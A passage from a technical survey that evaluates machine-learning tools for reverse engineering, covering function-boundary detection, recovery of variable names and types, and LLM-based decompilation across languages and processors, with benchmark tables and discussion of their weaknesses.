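To test this, Springer and colleagues randomized the value of every cc padding byte up to 20 bytes before each function. The programs still ran as before. The table gives F1 scores on the 64-bit files, using the corrected version of XDA.

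| Tool | Chromium | Chromium, random padding | Conti | Conti, random padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDi (learned) | 97.0% | 65.7% | 98.3% | 89.0% |
| XDA (learned) | 87.0% | 11.5% | 95.1% | 39.2% |
| Recurrent network (learned) | 84.7% | 19.0% | 97.2% | 41.4% |
| IDA Pro | 98.4% | 94.1% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| SMDA | 95.5% | 88.6% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Ghidra | 92.5% | 92.3% | 96.0% | 92.2% |
| Nucleus | 88.5% | 29.7% | 95.8% | 23.1% |
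| rev.ng | unfinished after 7 days | unfinished after 7 days | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The learned tools' losses ranged more widely than the 30 to 70 points the paper reports. XDA lost 75 points on Chromium, and DeepDi lost only 9 on Conti. The uncorrected XDA, whose training data had a gap before every function, fell even further, from 89.3% to 6.4% on Conti.

XDA's recall on Chromium fell to 6.7%. About 28% of Chromium's functions have no padding before them to randomize, but XDA must have missed most of those too. Its precision fell to 41%, so more than half of the function starts it reported were wrong.

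DeepDi probably held up better because it works on instructions. Its rule that every call target is a function start, which doesn't involve padding, may also have helped. It still lost a third of its score on Chromium, and Yu and colleagues themselves described padding instructions as "a strong indicator of function boundaries".

Training can't explain every such failure, because Nucleus also fails and has no learned parts. It decodes the binary from one end to the other, including padding, so a random padding byte can be read as the start of an instruction that runs into the next function. For instance, the byte b8 begins a five-byte instruction, so if it is the last byte of padding, the decoder takes the function's first four bytes as part of that instruction. Nucleus then detects that other code calls an address in the middle of an instruction, and tries to correct this by moving the function's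 start to the next instruction, which is wrong. This explanation doesn't apply to XDA or the recurrent network, which never decode instructions.

Springer and colleagues found that training on random padding did not fix the problem. The retrained recurrent network scored 38% on Chromium with random padding and 36% on the normal version. XDA scored about 2% on both, even though its scores during training had looked as good as before. Good results on held-out files from the training collection did not reveal the failure.

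These designs may still be able to learn more than padding. Yu and colleagues tested XDA on SPEC, a set of benchmark programs whose functions are mostly not aligned, and it had an F1 of at least 98.3% at every optimization level. IDA scored between 72.5% and 93.3%. However, Yu and colleagues split the binaries at random, so one build of a program could be in the training set and another in the test set, which again raises the problem of copied functions. The retraining failure may be due as much to the collection of 17 programs as to the models.

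Unusual padding also occurs in real malware. WineLoader fills the gaps between functions with c3, the return instruction, although nobody knows whether its makers did this on purpose. A later section covers deliberate attacks on function detectors.

### Linux-trained models on Windows files

Springer and colleagues concluded that the tools generalized well across file formats. That seems fair for the rule-based tools. But all three learned tools had been trained on Windows files, so the test files differed from their training data in compiler and programs, but not in format.

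In a more direct test, Yu and colleagues trained DeepDi and XDA on Linux programs built with GCC, then ran them on LLVM, a large compiler project, built for Windows with Microsoft's compiler.

| | DeepDi | XDA |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, instructions | 96.6–99.7% | 37.5–47.6% |
| Precision, function starts | 69.5–95.9% | 2.3–77.6% |
| Recall, function starts | 21.0–76.8% | 0.03–3.9% |

The ranges cover four optimization levels in training and four in testing. When the training data included other LLVM builds, both tools found function starts in the LLVM files with an F1 of at least 99.8%, so the files weren't hard in themselves.

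Padding between functions may partly explain XDA's collapse. Linux compilers usually pad with instructions that do nothing, such as the byte 90, while Microsoft's compiler uses the byte cc. A model that had learned to look for the Linux padding would not find it in programs built with Microsoft's compiler. The experiment can't confirm this, because the compiler, the operating system and the programs all changed at once.

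### Other optimization levels

Wang and colleagues varied only the optimization level. O0 means no optimization, and O1 to O3 are progressively more aggressive. They trained separate models on 64-bit Linux programs at each level and tested them on ten widely used programs absent from the training data, such as curl and OpenSSL. The table shows F1 for function starts.

| Model and training level | Tested on O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
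|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disa, O0 | 98.2% | 52.9% | 56.7% | 62.6% |
| XDA, O0 | 99.1% | 38.2% | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| Recurrent network, O0 | 98.4% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Disa, O3 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| XDA, O3 | 94.4% | 91.1% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Recurrent network, O3 | 95.0% | 84.7% | 90.7% | 90.5% |

Models trained on unoptimized code failed at every other optimization level, while those trained on heavily optimized code did well at every level. Unoptimized functions usually open with the same few bytes, beginning with 55, which save a register called the frame pointer. Optimizing compilers often leave these bytes out, so a function may open with an ordinary instruction that could occur anywhere, as `sum_array` does with b8. A model can score 99% on unoptimized code by learning little more than the fixed opening, but it can't rely on that opening in optimized code.

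*XDA* had reported that its model stayed accurate when trained at one optimization level and tested at another, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The new programs can't explain the difference, because the O0-trained XDA scored 99.1% on unoptimized builds of the same programs.

Wang and colleagues also used BinTuner, a tool that searches for combinations of compiler options that make a binary as different as possible from its unoptimized build. On four such programs, the O0-trained Disa scored between 56% and 74% at finding function starts. IDA, which uses rules written by experts, ranged from 45% to 94%, so it was not a dependable fallback. Every tool still identified instruction starts with an F1 of at least 96%, which suggests that the unusual options mainly changed how functions begin.

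### Obfuscated binaries

On obfuscated code, the learned tools sometimes did much better than the rule-based ones. Wang and colleagues tested how well the tools find function starts in the output of three obfuscators. Obfuscator-LLVM and Tigress complicate a program's logic before or during compilation. The third, desync-cc, inserts junk bytes that never run but make a disassembler start decoding in the wrong place. The table shows F1 for function starts in programs compiled at optimization level O2.

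| Tool | Obfuscator-LLVM | desync-cc | Tigress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disa | 88.0% | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepDi | 95.6% | 83.1% | 75.7% |
| XDA | 85.4% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| Recurrent network | 86.9% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| IDA Pro | 95.0% | 7.0% | 79.9% |
| Ghidra | 67.8% | 55.2% | 60.0% |

IDA's score ranged from 95% to 7% depending on the obfuscator. It was lowest on desync-cc, which left IDA unable to decode much of the code. Disa scored at least 88% on all three obfuscators, even though its training data included no obfuscated programs. When XDA and DeepDi made mistakes on desync-cc, they often marked junk bytes as function starts, particularly bytes that decode to "push", the instruction that begins many real functions. They also missed functions that began in other ways. This looks like the same problem that appeared with optimization levels.

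Narrower training data helped on one set of obfuscated programs and hurt on another. A version of Disa trained only on 64-bit Linux programs scored 99.4% on Obfuscator-LLVM, 11 points better than the general version, whose training data also included Windows and 32-bit programs. On the Tigress programs, which were Windows files, the Linux-only version scored 76.9%, 14 points worse than the general one. A narrower model can be the better choice if the user knows what kind of binary they will analyze, but an analyst with unknown malware often doesn't.

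### What is known about confidence

None of these studies measured calibration, although all the learned tools compute a score for each byte or instruction. *XDA* includes a receiver operating characteristic curve, but the curve measures ranking rather than calibration and covers only familiar data.

The padding experiment gives a rough idea of how confident one model was when it was wrong. Springer and colleagues' recurrent network marks a byte as a function start if its score is above 0.38, the threshold that gave the best F1 on the training data. On 64-bit Chromium with random padding, it found only 11.2% of the starts, so the other 88.8% scored 0.38 or lower. If the score is read as a probability, the network assigned at least 62% to the wrong answer for each start it missed.

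The study doesn't report how far below the threshold those scores lay. If they were mostly around 0.3 and other bytes scored near zero, a lower threshold would recover many of the functions. If they were as low as the scores of ordinary bytes, no threshold would separate the two.

Disa's probabilities would need particular care because Wang and colleagues trained it with a loss function that gives extra weight to function starts, which are rare. This weighting helps the model find them but can also distort its probabilities, much as a training set with too much malware does.

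Even if researchers measured calibration, the result could easily make a model look better than it is. Suppose one byte in 200 begins a function. A useless model that gives every byte a probability of zero would have an expected calibration error of only 0.005, because it is right about 199 bytes out of 200. To reveal the kind of failure that random padding causes, researchers would have to report confidence separately for the bytes where functions begin and for the bytes the model marks as starts.

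## Guessing variable names and types

A function start is somewhere in the bytes, and a detector only has to find it. A variable's original name is usually nowhere in a stripped binary, so a model has to guess it from how the program uses the variable. Guessing can work because programmers tend to choose the same names in similar situations. One example in *DIRE*, by Lacomis, Yin and colleagues (2019), contains this decompiled line:

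```c
V3 = mmap(0, V2, 1, 2, V1, 0);
```

The standard function `mmap` makes a file's contents available in memory. Its second argument is a length and its fifth identifies an open file. DIRE, the model the paper introduces, proposed `size` for V2 and `fd` (file descriptor) for V1, both the programmer's names. It proposed `buf` for V3, which the programmer had called `ret`.

### Learning names from use

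Earlier tools relied on hand-written rules, such as those for loop counters and for arguments passed to known functions. Abusabha and Hwang note that such rules do poorly on cases their writers didn't foresee.

DIRE learned from examples instead. Lacomis and colleagues compiled C projects from GitHub with debug information so that the decompiler could show the original variable names. They stripped the binaries, decompiled them again, and matched the variables in the two versions by the addresses of the instructions that used them. This gave them millions of decompiled functions with the original names, without any labelling by hand.

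Two years later, Chen and colleagues built DIRTY, which uses a transformer to predict types as well as names. It also takes in the decompiler's estimate of each variable's size, location and internal layout. For functions it had not seen in training, this layout information raised its accuracy on types from 49.9% to 56.4%.

A much simpler method does at least as well. STRIDE (Green, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) uses stored token sequences instead of a neural network. It records the sequences of 2 to 60 tokens that came before or after each variable in the training code, along with the five names that occurred most often with each sequence. For example, one sequence occurred with `this` 360 times, `data` 148 times and `self` 108 times. To name a new variable, STRIDE finds the longest stored sequences that match the surrounding code and adds up the scores of their names. On functions absent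 from the training data, it recovered 56.2% of names exactly, compared with 36.9% for DIRTY and 51.3% for VarBERT, a later transformer. This suggests that much of the task is recognizing surroundings that also appeared in the training code.

### Copied functions

In its best-known result, DIRE recovered 74.3% of variable names exactly. DIRTY recovered 66.4% of names and 75.8% of types. All three figures depend heavily on test functions that were also in the training data.

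| | All functions | Function also in training | Function not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE, names | 74.3% | 85.5% | 35.3% |
| DIRTY, names | 66.4% | 87.1% | 36.9% |
| DIRTY, types | 75.8% | 89.9% | 56.4% |

Both teams had put each binary entirely in either the training set or the test set, but the sets still overlapped because many binaries share library code. Judging by the figures, copied functions made up about 78% of the weight in DIRE's overall score and about 59% in DIRTY's score for names. This difference is why DIRTY's overall score for names is lower than DIRE's, even though DIRTY is the better model. DIRTY scored 81.4% when Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on DIRE's data.

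Lacomis and colleagues defend the overlap as realistic, since an analyst's binary will often include well-known libraries too. That is fair, but naming variables in copied functions doesn't require a neural network. STRIDE, which doesn't use one, got 98.8% of them right on DIRTY's data. An analyst is more likely to need help with code unique to a program, where the lower figures apply.

A test can be easier when the training data includes other functions from the same program. Green and colleagues compare VarBERT's results on two versions of one dataset. In unoptimized code decompiled with IDA, VarBERT recovered 54.0% of names when functions were split randomly between training and testing, but 44.8% when all functions from a binary stayed in the same set. Across two decompilers and four optimization levels, the gap was between 9 and 16 percentage points.

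Another weakness of the DIRTY data is that it still contains function names. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the code calls a function named `pic_is_unused`, and DIRTY proposes `pic` for an argument that the programmer had called `picture`. A properly stripped binary would not contain that hint. When Green and colleagues removed the function names, STRIDE's score on new functions fell only from 56.2% to 53.5%, although a transformer might depend on them more than STRIDE does.

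Changing the optimization level did little harm to DIRTY's accuracy, whereas the losses in finding function starts were large. DIRTY had trained only on unoptimized code, and on coreutils it predicted full types with 48.2% accuracy without optimization and 46.0% at each higher level. Chen and colleagues think the decompiler removes many of the differences before the code reaches DIRTY. A different decompiler could therefore also shift DIRTY's input away from its training data. *Revisiting Deep Learning for Variable Type Recovery* (2023) showed that DIRTY's design also works with Ghidra, but only after retraining on Ghidra's output.

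### Rare names

According to *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), more than half of the variable names in its training data occurred only once. The table shows the share of names recovered in tests by Green and colleagues, grouped by how often the correct name had occurred in training. The first two columns cover DIRTY's data without copied functions, and the last two cover VarBERT's data with functions assigned at random.

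| Times in training | DIRTY | STRIDE | VarBERT | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8.5% | 40.5% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| 11–100 | 29.6% | 56.1% | 18.8% | 53.8% |
| 101–1,000 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 60.8% |
| More than 100,000 | 63.3% | 59.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |

STRIDE's results show that the surrounding code often did contain enough evidence for a rare name. The transformers had learned to favour common ones.

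VarBERT also chooses from a fixed list of names, so it cannot produce a new one. In an example from the 2023 paper, it named a length `duk_len`, after an unrelated program in its training data. An analyst could easily take that as a sign that the binary contains code from that program. The paper's own model, GenNm, writes names piece by piece. On names not in the training data, its precision was 22.8%, compared with 8.5% for VarBERT.

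### Types missing from the list

DIRTY has the same restriction with types, since it can only choose from a fixed library. If a program defines a structure that isn't in the library, DIRTY can't predict it correctly, whatever evidence the binary contains. Chen and colleagues tried letting DIRTY assemble types from smaller pieces, but this lowered its overall accuracy in preliminary experiments.

A longer list would help only for a while. In *Beyond the Edge of Function*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied the types of 105 million variables and found that the number of distinct types *V* grows with the number of variables *n* roughly as

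$$V(n)=Kn^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

The rate at which new types appear is the derivative, *Kβn*<sup>*β*−1</sup>, which keeps falling but never reaches zero. If *β* were 0.5, four times as many variables would bring twice as many types. About 20% of types account for 80% of uses, so a model can have a good average score while failing on most types.

Some structure types also can't be distinguished using only the code of a single function. Li and colleagues found more than a million structure types that code accesses by reading eight bytes from the start of the structure. If a function does nothing else with a variable, the variable could have any of those types. A well-calibrated model should have low confidence in any one of them, unless a few are much more common than the rest.

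Li and colleagues therefore gave up on naming structures. Their model, ByteTR, labels each one as just a structure and replaces alternative names for a type with the underlying type, which is an easier task than DIRTY's. Its average precision was 75.8%, ranging from 82.7% on ARM processors to 68.1% on MIPS. ByteTR had trained on both, so this range reflects the difficulty of each instruction set rather than its unfamiliarity.

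### From one kind of Python project to another

Missing types are also a problem in source code, because Python programmers often leave them out. A model called Type4Py predicts them from a variable's name, the surrounding code and the other types visible in the file. It turns this information into a list of numbers and finds the closest training examples, so it can propose any type that occurred in training.

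In *Cross-Domain Evaluation of a Deep Learning-Based Type Inference System*, Gruner, Sonnekalb and colleagues (2022) tested how well type inference carries over between kinds of project. They collected 3,129 web projects with about 341,000 type annotations and 4,783 scientific projects with about 682,000. They also used ManyTypes4Py, an existing collection of mixed projects. They put each project entirely in the training, validation or test set. Splitting by file instead, as earlier work had done, raised F1 by 7 points.

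The table shows F1 on scientific projects. Rare types are those that occur fewer than 100 times in the dataset. The two pairs of rows use slightly different test sets because the researchers removed duplicates separately for each pair.

| Training data | All types | Common types | Rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 49.1% | 75.5% | 12.4% |
| Scientific | 55.3% | 80.3% | 22.7% |
| Mixed | 45.2% | 73.2% | 8.3% |
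| Scientific | 59.3% | 82.6% | 31.4% |

Training on mixed projects did not prepare the model for scientific ones. About 88% of the types in the scientific test set were missing from the mixed training data. Most of those types were rare, but together they covered 27% of the variables, so the model could have been right on at most 73%. F1 was 9 points lower even on common types, so missing types were not the only problem.

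Unfamiliar words mattered little. Between 5.6% and 7.6% of the words in the scientific code had no learned representation, but adding representations for most of them raised F1 by less than one point.

Gruner and colleagues tried two ways to adapt the model without labels from the new kind of project, and neither helped. Further training on labelled scientific code brought the model to about the level of one trained on scientific code from the start, but an analyst with a stripped binary from an unknown source has no such labels.

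### Writing the type definition

A language model can write out a type definition instead of choosing one from a list, so it has a chance of getting a new type right. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz took this approach in *Idioms*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. They trained open language models of up to 7 billion parameters to turn pseudo-C into source code and definitions of the structures that code uses. The input includes the target function, the functions that call it or that it calls, and then the callers and callees of those functions, as far as space allows.

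Idioms produced code that passed the tests for 54.4% of the functions in ExeBench, a benchmark of C functions from GitHub. LLM4Decompile, an earlier model for whole-program decompilation, reached 46.3%. But those tests check the code's behavior, not its variable names, and only 0.5% of the variables in ExeBench have a programmer-defined structure or similar type.

Dramko and colleagues therefore built RealType, in which 26.4% of variables have such a type. These types average 17.6 fields, including nested ones. They removed near-copies of repositories and did not divide any project between the training and test data. The table shows the share of variables that Idioms got exactly right. The last two rows cover only variables with programmer-defined types.

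| | ExeBench | RealType, unoptimized | RealType, O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 20.6% | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| Variable type | 58.2% | 38.3% | 32.6% |
| Structure layout | 34.5% | 15.0% | 12.3% |
| Structure layout and all names | 20.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% |

Idioms trained a separate model for each benchmark, so the drop from ExeBench to RealType comes from harder code, not from a difference between training and test data. On unoptimized RealType code, LLM4Decompile got 3.4% of names right. It got no structures right because it doesn't write definitions for them.

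This scoring is much stricter than DIRTY's. If the scoring program can't match the operations in a predicted function to those in the original, it counts every variable in that function as wrong. For function parameters, which are easy to match, Idioms got 48.7% of types right on unoptimized code but recovered only 13.3% of structure layouts.

The neighbouring functions helped most with structures. In the best model, they raised the share of correct layouts from 9.2% to 15.1%, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that 44% of variables pass from one function to another. When the input doesn't determine the right type definition, the models sometimes keep writing definitions that the code never uses. Dramko and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to produce arbitrary definitions in such cases.

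### How a plausible name misleads

One function in *Idioms* searches a hash table, which stores each item at a position computed from its key. This table keeps its items in a single array, and if a position is taken, the program tries another. The function returns the position where it found the item. A version of Idioms given only this function, without the neighbouring functions, produced readable code that describes a different design.

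| | Original | Idioms without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Returned value | `index` | `hash_val` |
| Stored items | an array of pointers | records with the fields `key`, `value` and `next` |

The field `next` suggests that items sharing a position form a linked list, and an analyst who believed this might waste time looking for the code that follows the list. The name `hash_val` could do more damage, because a hash value looks like a harmless number and the analyst might not check that it stays within the array. The name `index` would prompt that check, which matters because a value that is too large could make the program read or overwrite other memory. When the model also saw the neighbouring functions, it wrote `index` and got the layout right.

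Dramko and colleagues say that the decompiled code is consistent with both versions, but the location of one pointer contradicts the incorrect version. The binary calls the table's comparison function through a pointer stored 24 bytes into the structure, while the incorrect definition puts it at byte 16. A program could check for such conflicts automatically, but it could not detect that `hash_val` is a bad name.

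A model's confidence can't easily replace such a check. Suppose a model gives `size` a probability of 0.4, `len` 0.35 and `length` 0.2. Its confidence in `size` is low, although all three names would serve the analyst well. For another variable, it might give `index` 0.4 and `hash_val` 0.35, where the choice matters a great deal. Even perfect calibration on exact names would not separate these cases. The experiments on DIRE, DIRTY, Type4Py and Idioms scored the models' answers but not their confidence, so how well calibrated the models are is still unknown.

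### C++ and malware

Chen and colleagues say that DIRTY can run on programs written in other languages, where it will try to predict the C type that fits best. About 6% of the programs in its data were in C++, which gives limited evidence of how well this works. In functions that were not in the training data, DIRTY correctly identified the standard C++ string type 47.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for `int`. Its most common mistake was to label the string as an array of 32 characters, which may be the right size but doesn't show what the variable is for.

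Malware is a larger gap. The test sets for all these models came from open-source software. Dramko and colleagues warn that malware may differ from it systematically, particularly because malware writers often obfuscate their code. They suggest first undoing the obfuscation with a separate tool, but don't say what happens when that fails.

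## Decompiling programs written in languages other than C

Some language models, such as Idioms, rewrite a whole function as source code instead of only suggesting names and types for a decompiler's output. *Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli et al., 2026) lists 18 such decompilers published since 2024. Fourteen handle only C, two handle C and C++, one handles CUDA (a C-like language for graphics processors) and one handles Dart. An analyst with a program compiled from Rust or Go will usually have to rely on a model trained on little similar code.

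### From machine code to source code

Some of these models read assembly, which is machine code written out as text. Others rewrite the pseudo-C from a conventional decompiler such as Ghidra. Either way, training minimizes log loss, added up over the tokens of the original source code:

$$L=-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the *t*-th token, *y<sub>t</sub>*, based on the input *x* and the tokens before it. This loss rewards resemblance to the original text, as Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, point out, and doesn't check what the code does. For example, if a model wrote `i <= count` instead of `i < count` in `sum_array`, only one token would be wrong, but the function would read past the end of the array.

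Models that read assembly depend on C because nearly all their training pairs come from C programs. Models that read pseudo-C depend on it in a second way, because the conventional decompiler interprets every binary as if it came from C. *Oxidizer* (Liu, Basque et al., 2026) describes how this affects Rust. A C string ends with a zero byte, while Rust stores a string's length separately, so decompilers often fail to recognize Rust strings. Rust also has enums, whose values can take one of several named forms, each with its own data. In pseudo-C, code that checks a value's form becomes a series of raw memory reads and comparisons.

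### Retraining for each language

In *Beyond the C*, Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt (2022) made an early attempt to decompile programs written in languages other than C. They treated assembly and source code as plain text, so that they could support a new language by collecting new training pairs. They trained separate models for C, Fortran, Go and OCaml, and scored them by edit distance, roughly the share of tokens a person would have to change to recover the original source.

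With small training sets, the average edit distance was 0.60 for C, 0.63 for Fortran, 0.74 for Go and 0.77 for OCaml. A larger C model trained on two million functions reached 0.46, but a larger OCaml model trained on 700,000 reached only 0.60, probably because many of its training examples were not complete functions. The tool that split the source code into functions often made mistakes with OCaml.

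Each model was tested on the language it was trained on, so these scores don't show how the models perform on unfamiliar languages. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt warn that a neural decompiler, unlike a conventional one, can't reject input it is unable to handle. It always produces some output, which may be nonsense if the input is very different from its training data.

### Six languages compared

In a more direct test, Kohli and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 to translate 50 C functions from ExeBench into C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, then checked that the translations gave the same results as the originals. They compiled each version for x86-64 with and without optimization, stripped the binaries and decompiled them into pseudo-C with Ghidra. They then prompted two open general-purpose models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.8 (27 billion), to turn the pseudo-C back into the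 original language, which they named in the prompt.

The table shows Gemma's results. In the last two columns, the model could revise its code once after receiving the compiler's error messages.

| Original language | Compiled, first attempt | Ran correctly, first attempt | Ran correctly after feedback | Ran correctly after feedback, output in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 56% | 47% | 59% | 59% |
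| C++ | 94% | 11% | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 85% | 9% | 11% | 29% |
| Rust | 68% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Go | 44% | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| Ada | 16% | 1% | 1% | 13% |

On its first attempt, Qwen got 42% of the C functions right and 13% of those in C++ and Fortran, but none in Rust, Go or Ada.

Memorization may explain part of the gap between C and the other languages. ExeBench is public and older than both models, so the original C functions may have been in their training data, but the new translations can't have been. On the other hand, translations of short C functions probably use few of the features that make Rust and Go hard to decompile, so real programs in those languages could be harder.

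Kohli and colleagues didn't test the largest closed models, which may do considerably better. Model size mattered for C, where a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma got 37% of functions right on its first attempt, ten percentage points less than the larger version.

### Functions that compile but can't be called

A program can call a function only if the call matches the function's signature, which consists of its name, the types of its parameters and the type of its result. After feedback, 80% to 88% of the C++ and Rust outputs compiled but had a signature that didn't match the test program's call.

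Rust makes this mistake easy. A Rust programmer might declare the summing function like this:

```rust
fn sum_array(values: &[i32]) -> i32
```

The single parameter is a slice, which combines an array's address with its length. The compiled function receives these as two separate values, much as the C version receives `values` and `count`, so a model could reasonably write a Rust function with two parameters. That function would compile and its loop could be correct, but a program written to pass one slice couldn't call it.

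Most of the Rust functions never ran, so the score of 1% doesn't mean the logic was wrong in the other 99%. An analyst who only wants to read the code might still find many of them useful. The Fortran outputs are more worrying, since 82% of them ran and returned wrong results. Most of the Ada outputs didn't compile even after feedback.

The signature problem may also make the table's compilation figures hard to compare across languages. The figure for C appears to count only functions that compile together with the code that calls them, while the figures for the other languages include functions that no other code could call. C's 56% therefore isn't evidence that the model is worse at writing C than C++.

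### Why output in C worked better

For every language except Go, the model did better writing C than writing the program's original language. Pseudo-C is already close to C, so the model mainly has to tidy it and remove code that the original compiler added. To write Rust, it also has to identify which Rust constructs the decompiler broke up.

Removing the added code is still difficult. On the first attempt, only 4% to 36% of the C outputs compiled, depending on the original language. Go and Rust had the lowest rates. Their binaries include checks that stop the program when an array index is out of range, and Go's also include code that schedules tasks and frees unused memory. The model often failed to separate this added code from the function's own logic.

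The test's design may explain part of C's advantage. Before feedback, the model correctly decompiled 17% of the Fortran functions into C and 9% into Fortran. For the C++ functions, it got 14% right in C and 11% in C++. The gaps widened after feedback, perhaps because compiler errors could reveal a wrong signature only when the function was compiled together with its caller. An analyst with an unknown binary wouldn't usually have the original calling code, so wouldn't get that help.

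Pseudo-C was a much less useful input for programs in the other languages than for C programs. When the model wrote C after feedback, switching its input from assembly to pseudo-C raised its score on C programs from 36% to 59%, but raised its average across the other five languages only from 15% to 17%. This fits the idea that Ghidra's rules recover much of the structure of a C program but little of the structure of a Rust or Go program.

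### A common format across processors

Pseudo-C helps much more when the source language is C and the processor changes. Kohli and colleagues compiled 500 C functions for nine instruction sets at five optimization levels, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000 binaries. The table shows the share of functions that ran correctly after decompilation by each of three decompilers. Agent4Decompile, the best of the eight they tested, repairs its output over several rounds using errors from compiling and running it. LLM4Decompile has two versions, one that takes pseudo-C as input and one that takes assembly.

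| Instruction set | Agent4Decompile (pseudo-C) | LLM4Decompile (pseudo-C) | LLM4Decompile (assembly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 64% | 32% | 22% |
| x86-32 | 68% | 33% | 0% |
| AArch64 (64-bit ARM) | 63% | 29% | 4% |
| RISC-V | 61% | 13% | 5% |
| 32-bit ARM, two types | 61% | 28–29% | 3% |
| ARM microcontrollers, two types | 40–41% | 21–22% | 2% |
| MIPS | 66% | 30% | 3% |

LLM4Decompile was trained on x86-64 programs. The version that takes assembly as input was almost useless on every other instruction set, even the closely related x86-32. The version that takes Ghidra's pseudo-C did nearly as well on most of them as on x86-64, because Ghidra had already translated the unfamiliar instructions into a format the model was trained on. It did much worse on RISC-V, though, so this advantage depends on how well Ghidra handles each processor.

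Every decompiler that read pseudo-C had difficulty with the microcontrollers. They use Thumb-2, a compact instruction format common in the firmware of small devices, so this weakness affects binaries that analysts often need to examine.

Optimization lowered scores less. Agent4Decompile's score fell from 64% without optimization to 59% at O1, 56% at O2 and 54% at O3. It was 58% on code that the compiler had optimized for size.

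### Passing the tests with the wrong behavior

The functions that "ran correctly" may not be correct, because they only had to pass a fixed set of tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski examined how much such tests miss. Their method runs the original C function on automatically generated inputs, searching for ones that reach new parts of its code. It then runs the decompiled version on the same inputs and compares the results, including changes to memory that the program's other functions could read.

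The ExeBench function `decode6` converts a position in a sequence into coordinates in a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. None of the ten supplied tests reaches that last band. Output from SK2Decompile, a model that rewrites pseudo-C, passed all ten tests but merged the fixed width of six and the width of the current band into a single variable. For one input in the last band, it returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6). It was wrong on 30 of 100 generated inputs.

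Across eight systems, 4.9% of the outputs that passed every supplied test behaved differently on at least one generated input. This is a lower limit, since more inputs might reveal more differences. But the share is fairly small, so the fixed tests that Kohli and colleagues used are probably a reasonable guide for short C functions.

The problem was larger in real projects. On 291 functions from GitHub libraries, Ghidra's pseudo-C compiled for 75% of them and matched the original's behavior for 74%. After LLM4Decompile rewrote it, 90% compiled but only 62% matched. The rewriting fixed 42 functions that Ghidra had gotten wrong but broke 77 that Ghidra had gotten right.

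Some rewritten functions also lost their vulnerabilities. The researchers decompiled 287 functions with known flaws and ran the results on inputs that crash the original. LLM4Decompile produced 183 versions that compiled, and 25 of those no longer crashed. The same happened with 11 of 66 from GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, when it worked from assembly. It never happened with Ghidra's own output. Someone searching the models' code for flaws could wrongly conclude that the binary was safe.

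Invented types, fields and function calls may partly explain why decompiled code behaves differently from the original. When Ghidra can't determine a type, it writes a placeholder such as `undefined4`, meaning four bytes of unknown type. LLM4Decompile removed about 98% of these placeholders and similar artifacts, often replacing them with invented types or fields. Among all the systems' outputs for the GitHub functions, those with invented types, fields or function calls behaved differently from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. Harder functions may lead to both inventions and errors, so the inventions may not be the whole cause.

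A placeholder shows the analyst where the decompiler failed. A model that replaces it with a plausible type removes that warning without supplying another. These experiments show how often output is wrong even though it compiles or reads well, but none of them measured the models' confidence, and the models may have given some of the wrong output a low probability. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt built a viewer that colors each token by its probability and suggested that people could use it to find mistakes, but they didn't test whether the low-probability tokens were the wrong ones.

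### A decompiler for Rust

Oxidizer instead uses hand-written rules designed for Rust. It first compares the binary with signatures of standard library functions from each version of the Rust compiler between 1.39 and 1.93, and picks the version with the most matches. The version matters because the compiler can arrange a structure's fields differently from one version to the next. Oxidizer then loads the library's types for that version, removes the cleanup code and safety checks that the compiler added, infers the remaining types and rebuilds Rust constructs such as enums.

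Liu, Basque and colleagues tested Oxidizer on 12,472 functions from well-known Rust projects. The original functions averaged 22 lines, Oxidizer's versions averaged 41, and those from Hex-Rays, the decompiler sold with IDA Pro, averaged 48. Oxidizer identified 30% of the variables with structure types, while Hex-Rays identified 0.3%. But only 8% of Oxidizer's structure predictions were right, partly because it produced many variables that the original didn't have.

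In a study with 37 participants, those using Oxidizer scored 87% on four tasks and took about 33 minutes on average, while those using Hex-Rays scored 68% and took about 41 minutes. But Oxidizer's rules also depend on familiar input, and a new compiler version may require new type data or new rules.

The same researchers gave LLM4Decompile the pseudo-C of 1,562 functions from a Rust version of coreutils. In 84% of cases it failed obviously, either repeating the same tokens or running out of space before finishing. The researchers read 30 of the remaining outputs and found serious errors in 28, including invented structures, wrong constants and missing code. ChatGPT wrote much more readable Rust for one function that encrypts files, but made up function signatures, function calls and strings.

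### Malware and vulnerability detectors

Malware is harder to use as a test because its source code is rarely available. Liu, Basque and colleagues ran Oxidizer on eight pieces of Rust malware and found that its output was about 30% shorter than Hex-Rays's, but without the source code they could not check its accuracy.

*LLM4CodeRE* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a decompiler trained on malware. The paper reports that 86% of the programs the decompiler wrote could be "re-executed", compared with 48% for LLM4Decompile. "Re-executed" means only that a program compiled and ran within time and memory limits, so a program that did nothing would pass. The paper also measures similarity to reference source code, but those references came from Ghidra, so a high score shows agreement with Ghidra, including any mistakes. The results give little evidence about whether the model recovers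 what malware does.

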